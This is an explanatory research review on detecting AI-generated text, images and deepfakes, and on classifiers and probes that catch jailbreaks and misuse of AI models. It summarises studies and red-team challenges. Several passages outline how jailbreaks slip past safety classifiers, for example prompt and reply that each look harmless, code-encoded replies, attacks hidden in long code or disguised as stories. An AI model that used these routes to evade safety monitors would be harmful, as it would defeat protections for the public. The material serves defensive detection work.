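For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. The 4,763 generators that came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face all appear to be latent diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a compressed version of it. Many are adaptations of a single model, Stable Diffusion.

To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Park and Owens always trained on 100,000 images but drew them from between 3 and 3,333 of the Hugging Face models. Detection of images from unseen generators improved steadily with the number of training generators and began to level off beyond about 1,000. Every training generator was a latent diffusion model, yet the gains were largest for other types of generator, such as GANs (an older design).

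Park and Owens compared detectors trained on equal numbers of images from 1,000 randomly chosen models and from 10 of the most downloaded models, which a defender might prefer to imitate because attackers are most likely to use them. Training on the random thousand always gave the better detector. Adding images from the same generators stopped helping much at about 27,000 images.

The number of generators is a poor measure of variety, though. Park and Owens also picked 19 generators by hand to cover several types. A detector trained on fewer than half as many images, all from these 19, did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on all 4,763 latent diffusion models. Training on both sets worked even better.

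Another of Park and Owens's results allows a rough comparison between breadth and closeness. A detector trained on GenImage, an earlier dataset with images from only eight generators, was 99.0% accurate on new images from those eight, compared with 95.7% for the best Community Forensics detector. On Park and Owens's own test set of 21 generators, the GenImage detector was 81.8% accurate and theirs was 89.2%. The detector with broader training was therefore about 3 points less accurate on the eight generators that GenImage covers, but about 7 points more accurate on the set of 21. The two detectors also differed in design and image resolution, which may explain part of both gaps.

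### Deepfakes from the wild

Images that people circulate are harder to detect than new laboratory images. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes in 2024 on social media or the detection site TrueMedia.org. They tested three published detectors for each medium, then trained them further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table gives the average AUC of the three detectors.

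| Medium | Detectors' original test data | Items from the wild | Items from the wild, after training on others like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The last column is close to a matched-data result. For audio, training on real examples recovered about four-fifths of the loss, so most of the loss came from the training data rather than from fake speech closely resembling genuine speech. The audio figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors when no source could settle whether a clip was fake, and this favours clips that detectors can recognise.

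Performance on images recovered much less, probably because the researchers had only about 1,200 of them for further training. The best commercial image detector had an AUC of 0.90 on the same collection, so detection is possible on these images. All three media may be harder to classify in this collection than in everyday use, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves.

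More recent detectors have the same problem. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialised image detectors on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, many of which had circulated as evidence for claims about the news. The detectors' detection rates for the AI images were 21 to 70 percentage points lower than their averages across eight earlier benchmarks. The detector with the best average on those benchmarks caught only 23% of the AI images, at a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Its training data included one collection covering many types of generator and another taken from social networks.

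Some of these fakes are small edits to real photographs. Somebody removed two parked vehicles from one picture to suggest that a fire hazard had gone. Training a detector on whole images from a thousand more generators might not teach it to notice such edits. Eight general-purpose AI models had an average accuracy of 73%, compared with 58% for the specialised detectors, when AI images and photographs count equally. These models can sometimes use knowledge of events. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, a clue that doesn't depend on the generator.

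Material from the internet can contain artefacts too. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports a shortcut in the metadata of Chameleon, a benchmark of images from online art communities, so a high score on it may be weak evidence of performance on other images.

### Varied attacks and narrow human text

For text, the most direct comparison is *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2024), which uses small models that are now several generations old. It studies news-like posts of about 500 characters. The researchers had language models continue the first ten words of CNN articles, and used the original articles as the human examples. They trained one detector only on text from Mistral and another on a mixture of text from Mistral, Gemma and Phi. They set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of about 5% on CNN articles.

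They then tested both on Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral, so the Mistral detector was the close copy. It caught 93% of Zephyr's posts, and the mixed detector caught 95%. The researchers also tried six simple changes to how Zephyr generated or worded its text. Depending on the change, the Mistral detector caught between 58% and 90% of the posts, and the mixed detector caught between 84% and 96%. Including other models did not reduce detection when the close copy was a good guess, and it helped a lot when the attacker's method varied.

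Both detectors wrongly flagged far more human text when it came from another source. The mixed detector flagged 6% of CNN articles but 40% of BBC articles, and the Mistral detector flagged 4% and 32%. If 1 post in 1,000 were AI-written and the mixed detector caught 95% of those, about 1 in 64 flagged posts would be AI-written on a platform where human posts resembled CNN articles. If they resembled BBC articles, it would be about 1 in 420.

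Adding more generators could not have fixed this, because the training data contrasted every AI text with the same CNN articles. The detectors could therefore treat the habits of one American newsroom as signs of human writing. Fast-DetectGPT, which had not learned from CNN articles, flagged 5% of the articles from each source.

Researchers studying faked faces tried the opposite approach, with varied real images and only one simple kind of fake. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a detector trained on 25,000 real images from 50 domains, and on fakes made by blending real images with altered copies of themselves. Its average AUC was 0.913, better than that of leading detectors trained on actual deepfakes from an older standard dataset. Both the real images and the fakes differed from those in the older dataset, so the result doesn't show how much the more varied real images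 contributed.

The real images in this experiment came from ScaleDF, a collection that also contains 8.8 million fakes made by 102 methods. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million items from ScaleDF to 2.3 million existing training images of faces, and the detector's AUC on deepfake benchmarks fell by about 4.9%. The paper attributes this to a poor balance between kinds of data, so adding a lot of varied data can apparently crowd out more useful examples.

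There is some evidence that the choice of genuine examples matters less when the collection is very large. Park and Owens tried two quite different sets of real photographs and found only marginal differences in detection. But they were testing whether the photographs needed to match the subjects of the generated images, not how many false alarms a new source would cause.

### Adding an automated attacker

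Collecting generators is one way to get varied imitations, and adversarial training is another. In this method, an automated attacker produces examples that the current detector tends to miss, the detector learns from them, and the attacker then adapts to the improved detector. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, used it to build a detector called REACT from small amounts of training data. Each round has four steps:

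1. A language model rewrites a training text to look more human, with earlier texts as a guide.
2. The detector labels the rewritten text as human or AI.
3. A second, smaller model on the attacker's side learns to predict the detector's labels, which helps the attacker choose better guides later.
4. The detector trains on the original text and on the rewritten one, which counts as AI-written.

Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four datasets, using between 32 and 256 labelled examples for training. Its F1 score averaged 93.7%, and the best of eight other detectors averaged 88.8%. Most of the benefit came with the smallest training sets. With 32 examples, REACT averaged 91% and an ordinary RoBERTa detector 80%, but with 256 they averaged 96% and 95%. Adversarial training may therefore suit a defender who has caught only a few real attacks, but it seems to add little to detection of unaltered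 text once the defender has a few hundred.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether REACT resists attackers other than the one it trained against. They used four attacks from earlier research, all of which alter finished AI text by changing words, rephrasing it or translating it into another language and back. On average, 10.0% of these attacks got past REACT, 3.7 percentage points fewer than got past the best rival in each setting. REACT's robustness extended beyond its training attacker, although one of the four attacks resembles that attacker because it also rewrites text to look human. None of the four involves fine-tuning the generator, which made tweets much harder to detect.

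False positives are also a concern. Each round adds another example of AI text, while the human examples stay the same. Duan and colleagues gave the rewritten texts less weight in training because this imbalance could bias the detector. They report some success on datasets that REACT was not trained on, but a defender would still need to check its false-positive rate on human text from the platform where it would be used.

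### How detectors age

Even a good set of proxies becomes outdated. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions of models from seven families. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, had its largest drop between two releases of a model on Claude Haiku. Its average AUC fell from 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 0.65 on the October version. On paraphrased social media posts, its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.39, which means it tended to rate human posts as more AI-like than Claude's.

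Newer models aren't always harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.83 between the first and last of three versions of Qwen. RADAR, an adversarially trained detector, lost only 0.02 on the new Haiku. A defender can't assume that detectors get worse at a fixed rate, or that they will all fail on the same new model.

In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) trained a separate RoBERTa detector on text from each of several OpenAI and Anthropic models and tested it on text from the others. The table shows how much AI-generated text the detectors for the oldest and newest OpenAI models caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

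| Model that wrote the text | Detector trained on GPT-3.5 | Detector trained on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 98% |

In one model family, detectors transferred better from new models to old ones than from old to new, but the reverse was true for Claude. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's text, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's. In both families, a defender who replaced all the old training text with text from the newest model would lose much of the ability to detect the oldest model. Attackers don't always use the newest model, so it is safer to add new text and keep some of the old.

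Zero-shot detectors also become less effective against newer models. On academic writing, David found that Binoculars caught 62% of GPT-3.5's text at a false-positive rate of 1%, but none of GPT-4o's, even though its AUC on GPT-4o was still 0.88.

Malware researchers have a stricter way to measure how detectors age. The TESSERACT framework, which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019, requires every training sample to be older than every test sample. Otherwise a detector can learn from malware newer than the samples it is tested on. Harmless and malicious samples must also come from the same period, so that the detector can't use a sample's age as a clue. By the first rule, the GPT-3.5 column in the table is a fair test of ageing and the o4-mini column is not, although the o4-mini column is useful to a platform whose attackers use old models. Park and Owens report that Epstein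 and colleagues ran a similar test on images, training on generators up to a certain year and testing on later ones.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) measured the decline on images from real misinformation. It compared 10,866 AI-generated images, which X users had identified in Community Notes (the platform's public corrections) between 2023 and 2025, with real images from misleading posts. A detector called RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. By then it also flagged about 31% of the real images, so it was not much better than chance. The paper gives results at both dates for two other detectors. The detection rate fell by 29 percentage points for the specialised one and 20 for the general-purpose one. The false-positive rates stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the AI images had changed more than the real ones.

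Updating a detector's training data can help, but the benefit varies. *EvoBench* reports that adding text from the first version of a model family to one detector's training data raised its AUC by about 0.05 on later versions of GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 on later versions of GPT-4o. The published comparison doesn't test adding the same amount of text from an unrelated model, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

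### What a fixed budget buys

Training a detector on a wider range of models can lower its performance at strict thresholds. David also trained detectors on several models at once, some on one company's models and some on both companies'. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector trained on both companies' models caught less text from seven of the eight models than the single-company detectors did. For GPT-4o, the share of text caught fell from 73% to 38%. These averages come from only three training runs, and the combined detector's results for GPT-4o ranged from 8% to 90%, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

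A second measure from the same experiment is more favourable to broader training. When set to catch 90% of an OpenAI model's text, the detector trained only on OpenAI models had a false-positive rate between 0.23% and 1.16%, depending on the model. The combined detector's rate ranged from 0.53% to 0.60%. It did worse on the easiest model to detect but better on the hardest, which may suit a defender who doesn't know which model to expect.

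A defender with a fixed budget has at least five ways to spend it, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

| Option | What researchers have measured | What they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| More generators | Park and Owens found steady gains up to about 1,000 image generators, with the number of images fixed | The same experiment for text |
| More prompting styles | Quaremba and colleagues found that realistic prompts worked far better than one simple prompt | The effect of the number of styles |
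| Fine-tuned variants | Dawkins and colleagues found that single tuned proxies beat untuned ones | Several tuned proxies against the closest one |
| Wider human data | Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues found many more false positives on a new source | The gain from adding sources, with the attacks fixed |
| More frequent renewal | David found large losses between distant generations of models | The best schedule for a given cost |

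Nobody has compared all five at equal cost, so any ranking is partly a guess. For a text detector, a wider range of human text is probably the best thing to add first. Human text is available in large quantities, whereas a defender has to pay to generate text with a commercial model. Adding more varied human text also reduces false positives, which matter most when attacks are rare.

Fine-tuned variants are the next priority if attackers might tune their models, since tuning is cheap. After that, a few generators from different families are probably more useful than many versions of one. Varying the prompts while generating this text takes a defender little extra work, although the benefit of each added style is unknown.

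Retraining a detector for every minor release doesn't seem worthwhile, since the August 2024 version of GPT-4o lowered Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC by only about 0.03 compared with the May version. A wholly new generation of models can justify retraining, as the GPT-3.5 detector's fall from 97% to 22% shows. A defender can find out which case applies by testing the detector on a small sample from each new model before doing a full update.

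The most useful missing experiment would compare a group of tuned proxies with one close copy. PhantomHunter learned from several tuned models and worked well on new ones, but it also used traits shared within each model family, so its results don't show whether ordinary detectors would do as well. The tweets from Dawkins and colleagues would allow a direct test. One detector would learn from tweets by the target's sister model, and another from the same number of tweets spread across the six tuned models with a different base. If the second detector did as well as the first at a false-positive rate of 1%, a defender would have much less reason to find out which base model the attacker uses.

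## What changes when the attacker uses the defender's own model?

Unlike a platform that looks for AI-written posts, a company whose own model is being misused doesn't have to guess which model the attacker is using, because the attacker's requests arrive on its servers. It can check each request and reply, and stop a reply halfway through. It still has to guess which harmful requests people will make and how they will disguise them, usually with a jailbreak. Its imitation attacks are therefore conversations, and its detector sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

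### From written rules to a classifier

At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a set of written rules, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it lists forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. The method has five steps:

1. A language model that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests writes requests on every subject in the constitution, with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes accidental refusals.
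2. Software varies these conversations by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, alone or in combination.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them long or spread over several messages.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on this material and on harmless conversations from outside contractors. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the reply as the model writes it, and can cut it off.
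5. People try to break the result.

None of this requires examples from real attackers, and the company can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data. The company needs the permitted subjects because a classifier trained without them would block too many harmless questions.

For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test is weak evidence of how well a classifier could perform at a refusal rate customers would tolerate.

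Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version whose rules permitted many more subjects. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the unprotected model did (0.38 percentage points), which is not a statistically significant difference. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

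Some of the test prompts used disguises that weren't in the training data, which makes the 4.4% more convincing. But Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the classifiers' thresholds, so the figure may be slightly optimistic.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, describes the next test, a week in February 2025 when anyone could attack a protected model. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight until the last two days, when four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

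This is consistent with the 4.4%, which is an average over prompts that the researchers generated in advance. An attacker needs only one method that works and can keep trying until they find it. The challenge was also easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could retrain the classifiers and investigate users who repeatedly set them off.

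### What outside attackers revealed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found a more general weakness in the first version. People could get past it by making the prompt and the reply each look harmless when judged alone. For example, a reply in code may look harmless to a classifier that checks it without the prompt that defines the code.

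Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. They took the classifier they had trained to check prompts and ran it on the whole exchange, so they needed no new kind of training data. The first version had failed at least partly because its classifiers read prompts and replies separately, so more realistic training examples for the reply classifier might not have helped much.

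The exchange classifier took a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues also tried having a classifier that needs less compute pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The table shows how the four systems did. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

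| System | Testers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and the queries independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap that large between them and the separate classifiers only about one time in 20, so judging whole exchanges probably helped.

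Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging but far from proof that none exists. Nobody in the paid testing programme fully broke the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final version refused 0.05% of real traffic over a month from December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The new design can't explain the whole drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the old design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% counts every refusal, including any of real attacks, so the classifiers wrongly refused at most 500 conversations in a million.

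Outside testers improved this emulation in a way that more synthetic data probably could not have. The synthetic attacks came from techniques the researchers already knew, while the testers had a reason to look for others. The testers are still an imperfect substitute for real attackers, because they answer set questions for money and learn which answers passed.

### Classifiers that learn the disguise

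Commercial misuse detectors show the risk of relying on a request's disguise to classify it. *BELLS*, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tests detectors on harmful and harmless requests, with and without jailbreaks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) used it to test five commercial systems and judged none good enough for high-stakes use.

Some of these detectors flagged any request in a jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed a plain question about building a bomb. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories. General-purpose models did better when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

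The likely cause is an artefact of the training data. If almost every jailbreak template in the data contains a harmful request, and almost no harmless example uses a template, a classifier can separate the two classes by the template alone. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the companies' training data. The comparison is also a little unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, whose makers designed them to spot jailbreaks, not harmful topics. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues, however, that a filter in real use has to handle both.

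*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger test covering 33 systems, supports part of this finding and corrects another part. On harmless requests in jailbreak form, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks (95.3%) but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. On plain harmful content, however, the best specialised systems now match the best general-purpose models, at about 93% to 96%.

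Waibl and colleagues also found an artefact in their own test. They had used a Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests, and a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of harmful requests. After they had another model paraphrase the Mistral-written requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A detector may therefore look better than it is because it is related to the model that wrote the test requests.

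*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts can inflate scores. Fomin trained classifiers on a language model's activations for 18 public collections of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same collections, but 0.912 on entire collections left out of training. Eleven collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get those right by recognising the collection. Across the models tested, between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular collections. An AUC of 0.912 means the classifiers had also learned something more general, but the left-out collections are still mostly researchers' data rather than one company's real traffic.

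### Updating from real attacks

A company that sees its own traffic can keep adding to its training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much this helps, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week on the new prompts, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on correct human labels did no better. The first month of labelled data was important, though. With only one week of it, the self-labelling detector caught 97.3% even at a looser false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the one retrained on human labels still caught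 99.8%.

The dataset probably makes this look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing from 76 templates on a jailbreak-sharing website, according to how users' votes changed over time, and inserting harmful questions from other datasets. The same templates therefore recur, and new ones become common only gradually. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.

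Self-labelling fails when an attack is entirely new, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from the mistake. On two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak absent from its training data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful replies. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that tests what a prompt does:

1. It selects prompts that led to a harmful reply.
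2. A language model separates the harmful question from the text around it.
3. The detector puts ten other harmful questions into that text and sends them to a model.
4. If the replies cover at least five different kinds of harm, the text is probably a jailbreak.

This method caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so it seems best suited to finding new ones for analysts to examine.

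Once analysts have found one example of an attack, they can use emulation to produce more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write 1,000 variations on each. They trained a classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions of the strategies that the classifier had not seen.

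Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average when Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the generated variations, compared with 12% when they trained it on repeated copies of the original examples. Each original example already contains the attack procedure, so the model only has to generate ways attackers might vary it.

Peng and colleagues point out that this approach works only if the company notices a new attack early and can update its classifier quickly. The company must also be able to tolerate a few failures first. Those failures may be acceptable for spam, but not if a single answer could help somebody cause a catastrophe.

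### Probes on production traffic

Knowing which model the attacker uses doesn't help if the imitation prompts differ from real ones in some other way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts wrote and labelled the short attack prompts. The harmless data included real traffic with personal details removed, and the test traffic came from a different Google product than the training traffic.

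Prompt length was a major problem. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training on such prompts takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly trained the probes on short ones. They tested the probes on long prompts made by adding a request to large amounts of computer code. They also had Gemini disguise short attacks as stories.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
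|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| New probe design, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely affects the result when it sits among a million tokens of harmless code. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The new design averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, which works almost as well without any long training prompts. So changing the detector can be cheaper than improving the imitation if the defender knows how the imitation differs from real attacks.

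No such fix worked for disguised attacks. Every detector in the table missed at least a fifth of them, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They did lower the overall error by using the new probe for most prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% where the probe was least certain. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

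### What a private model takes away

Most of these methods stop working when attackers run a model on their own machines. The defender no longer has the prompts, so an exchange classifier has only half of the exchange. The defender also lacks the activations that a probe needs and the jailbreak text that Piet and colleagues' second detector needs. A detector of disguised requests may have nothing to detect, because attackers can download a model that doesn't refuse and use it without a jailbreak.

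The defender also loses the record of failed attempts. Attacking a company's model usually takes many tries, and each one may set off an alarm or give the company new training data. On a private model, attackers can practise unobserved and test their output against any publicly available detector before posting it.

Attackers who move to a private model also avoid the loss in performance that jailbreaks can cause. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A private model that never refuses doesn't need a jailbreak, although it may be less capable to begin with.

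The company started with less of an advantage against influence campaigns. Unlike a request for weapons instructions, which is harmful whoever makes it, a request for fifty cheerful tweets about a brand could come from an ordinary marketing department. The prompt alone may not reveal the misuse, so the company has to look at how the account behaves over time, much as a social media platform does.

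Some of what the defender has learned is still useful. If a platform confirms that even a few posts came from a campaign, it can generate variations on them and retrain its detector, as Peng and colleagues did with jailbreaks. But a post reveals much less about the attacker's procedure than a prompt does.

Better classifiers may also push attackers towards private models. ChatGPT's refusal apparently didn't stop the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Refusing to give weapons instructions can still prevent harm if no private model is good enough to replace the protected one. Writing social media posts takes much less capability, so an attacker who is refused is more likely to continue the campaign where the defender can't see it.

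## How can a defender test an emulation before relying on it?

Suppose a social media platform expects an influence campaign to post AI-written comments in the months before an election. The platform has generated imitation comments, trained a detector on them, and obtained 20 posts that it is confident came from a real campaign. Before relying on the detector, the platform can test it on less familiar attacks, look for artefacts, set a realistic threshold and use the 20 real posts carefully.

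### Less and less familiar attacks

The platform should keep some attacks out of training and arrange them roughly from most to least similar to the training data:

1. comments from the same model with a new prompt;
2. comments from another model in the same family;
3. comments from another company's model;
4. comments from a model that the platform has fine-tuned privately;
5. confirmed posts from real campaigns.

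The tweets that Dawkins and colleagues generated cover the second, third and fourth steps. The table shows results for one detector, trained on tweets from the untuned 1-billion-parameter Llama. The last column gives the matched-data accuracy for each test.

| Model that wrote the test tweets | Accuracy of the Llama-1B detector | Matched-data accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-1B | 98.1% | 98.1% |
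| Untuned Llama-8B | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Untuned GPT-4o | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Llama-1B tuned on 800 tweets | 56.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o tuned on 2,000 tweets | 51.4% | 71.9% |

The platform generates the attacks in the first four steps itself, so it can also measure matched-data accuracy in those steps and calculate how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the imitation. For the tuned GPT-4o, accuracy falls by about 47 points. About 26 of those points are lost even with matched data, so a better imitation could recover at most about 21 with this type of detector.

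The step at which accuracy drops suggests what the imitation lacks. If accuracy drops with a new prompt, that means the detector has learned how the platform worded its requests, so the platform should add prompts like those in threat reports. Even a new prompt can cause a large drop. In the Wikipedia experiment, changing the task alone took a detector from 100% accuracy to chance. If accuracy drops with another company's model, the platform should use more generators. If it drops after fine-tuning, that suggests the detector relies on the usual style of an AI assistant.

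If accuracy drops only on the real posts, the cause is harder to find, because those posts may differ from the imitations in context, editing, topic and author at once. The platform can vary these one at a time in new imitations and see which change reproduces the drop.

A platform that buys a detector can run the same sequence without knowing how the company trained it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was 94.5% accurate on tweets from the untuned GPT-4o and 49.4% accurate on tweets from the version tuned on 2,000 tweets.

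Researchers often skip such tests. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and found that 47% at least partly generalised their findings to models they had not tested, without enough evidence. Even versions of the same model can differ. When Evertz and colleagues used GPT-4 to find hateful tweets, the June 2023 version caught 82% and the January 2024 version caught 41%. The platform should therefore record the exact model version behind every imitation.

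The tests also have to exclude near-copies of the training data. In an experiment on detecting software flaws, Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test items to the training data, and the F1 score rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. Ten variations on one human post should therefore all go into the training data or all go into the test.

### Looking for artefacts

A detector can do well on several of these steps by using an artefact that all the imitations share. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common mistakes, including this one, and reports at least three of them in each of 30 papers from leading conferences. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment. The case studies in the 2020 paper suggest three checks.

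#### Train a naive detector

If a simple detector does as well as a sophisticated one, the data may be too easy. Arp and colleagues made this comparison on a recording of a small network infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks devices such as cameras. An intrusion detector called Kitsune, which combines 13 neural networks, caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6%. The attack flooded the network, and harmless activity seemed to stop when it began, so neither score is good evidence of how well the detector would catch a less conspicuous infection.

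The platform's naive detector could count emojis, characters, hashtags and links. The scale on which Dawkins and colleagues compared such features in AI and human tweets converts directly into an AUC. With *r* for a feature's value on that scale,

AUC = (1 + *r*) / 2.

For the untuned GPT-4o, counting emojis alone gives an AUC of 0.96 and counting characters gives 0.80. For the version tuned on 2,000 tweets, the same counts give about 0.53 and 0.54.

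A strong simple feature may be a real sign of a campaign rather than an artefact of the emulation. For example, a real campaign that used the untuned GPT-4o would also post too many emojis. Arp and colleagues point out that the same correlation can be a misleading shortcut in one setting and a valid signal in another. The platform has to judge whether a real campaign would have the feature, and reports on past campaigns can help.

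#### Remove suspect features

Arp and colleagues also examined software that identifies programmers by their coding style. It was trained on answers from a programming competition, where many entrants pasted their own template into every answer, including code they never used. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the software, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The software had relied heavily on the templates, but it didn't need them for most of its accuracy.

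The platform can do the same with links, hashtags and length. Asking the model to remove a difference may not be enough. Trokhymovych and colleagues told their models to match the length of the real messages, but the generated messages still averaged 136 characters, while the real ones averaged 156.

Overly regular timing and a lack of errors are easier to overlook. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated network scan in which every reply came after the same delay. It also warns about traffic without the errors and repeated packets that real networks produce. Imitation accounts that always reply after two minutes, or never post a broken link, would have similar flaws.

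#### Exchange the harmless data

A detector can also learn to separate malicious from harmless examples by where they were collected. Arp and colleagues trained detectors of Android malware on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. One detector, Drebin, caught 96% of the malware in this setup, but only 85% when all the apps came from Google Play. In the first setup, one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com. Because ten of every eleven apps were harmless, Drebin's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, and a defender who looked only at accuracy could have missed the problem.

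The platform can keep its imitations and swap the human comments for ones from another month, region or political group. If false positives rise sharply, the detector has learned the habits of the original commenters. Garcia Cordero and colleagues' tool, ID2T, reduces such incidental differences between attacks and harmless data by inserting synthetic attacks into a recording of the user's own network and copying many of that network's properties. The platform could likewise generate replies to its own current threads, but it would then count any real attacks already in those threads as harmless.

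### Setting the threshold

Suppose the platform receives 10 million posts a day and its staff can investigate 1,000. Even if staff had no real attacks to investigate, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.01% of harmless posts. The platform should choose the threshold on one set of recent harmless posts and measure the false-positive rate on another, since Arp and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the test data makes a detector look better than it is. The second set must also be large, because even if the detector flags none of 30,000 harmless posts, the platform can be only 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below about 0.01%.

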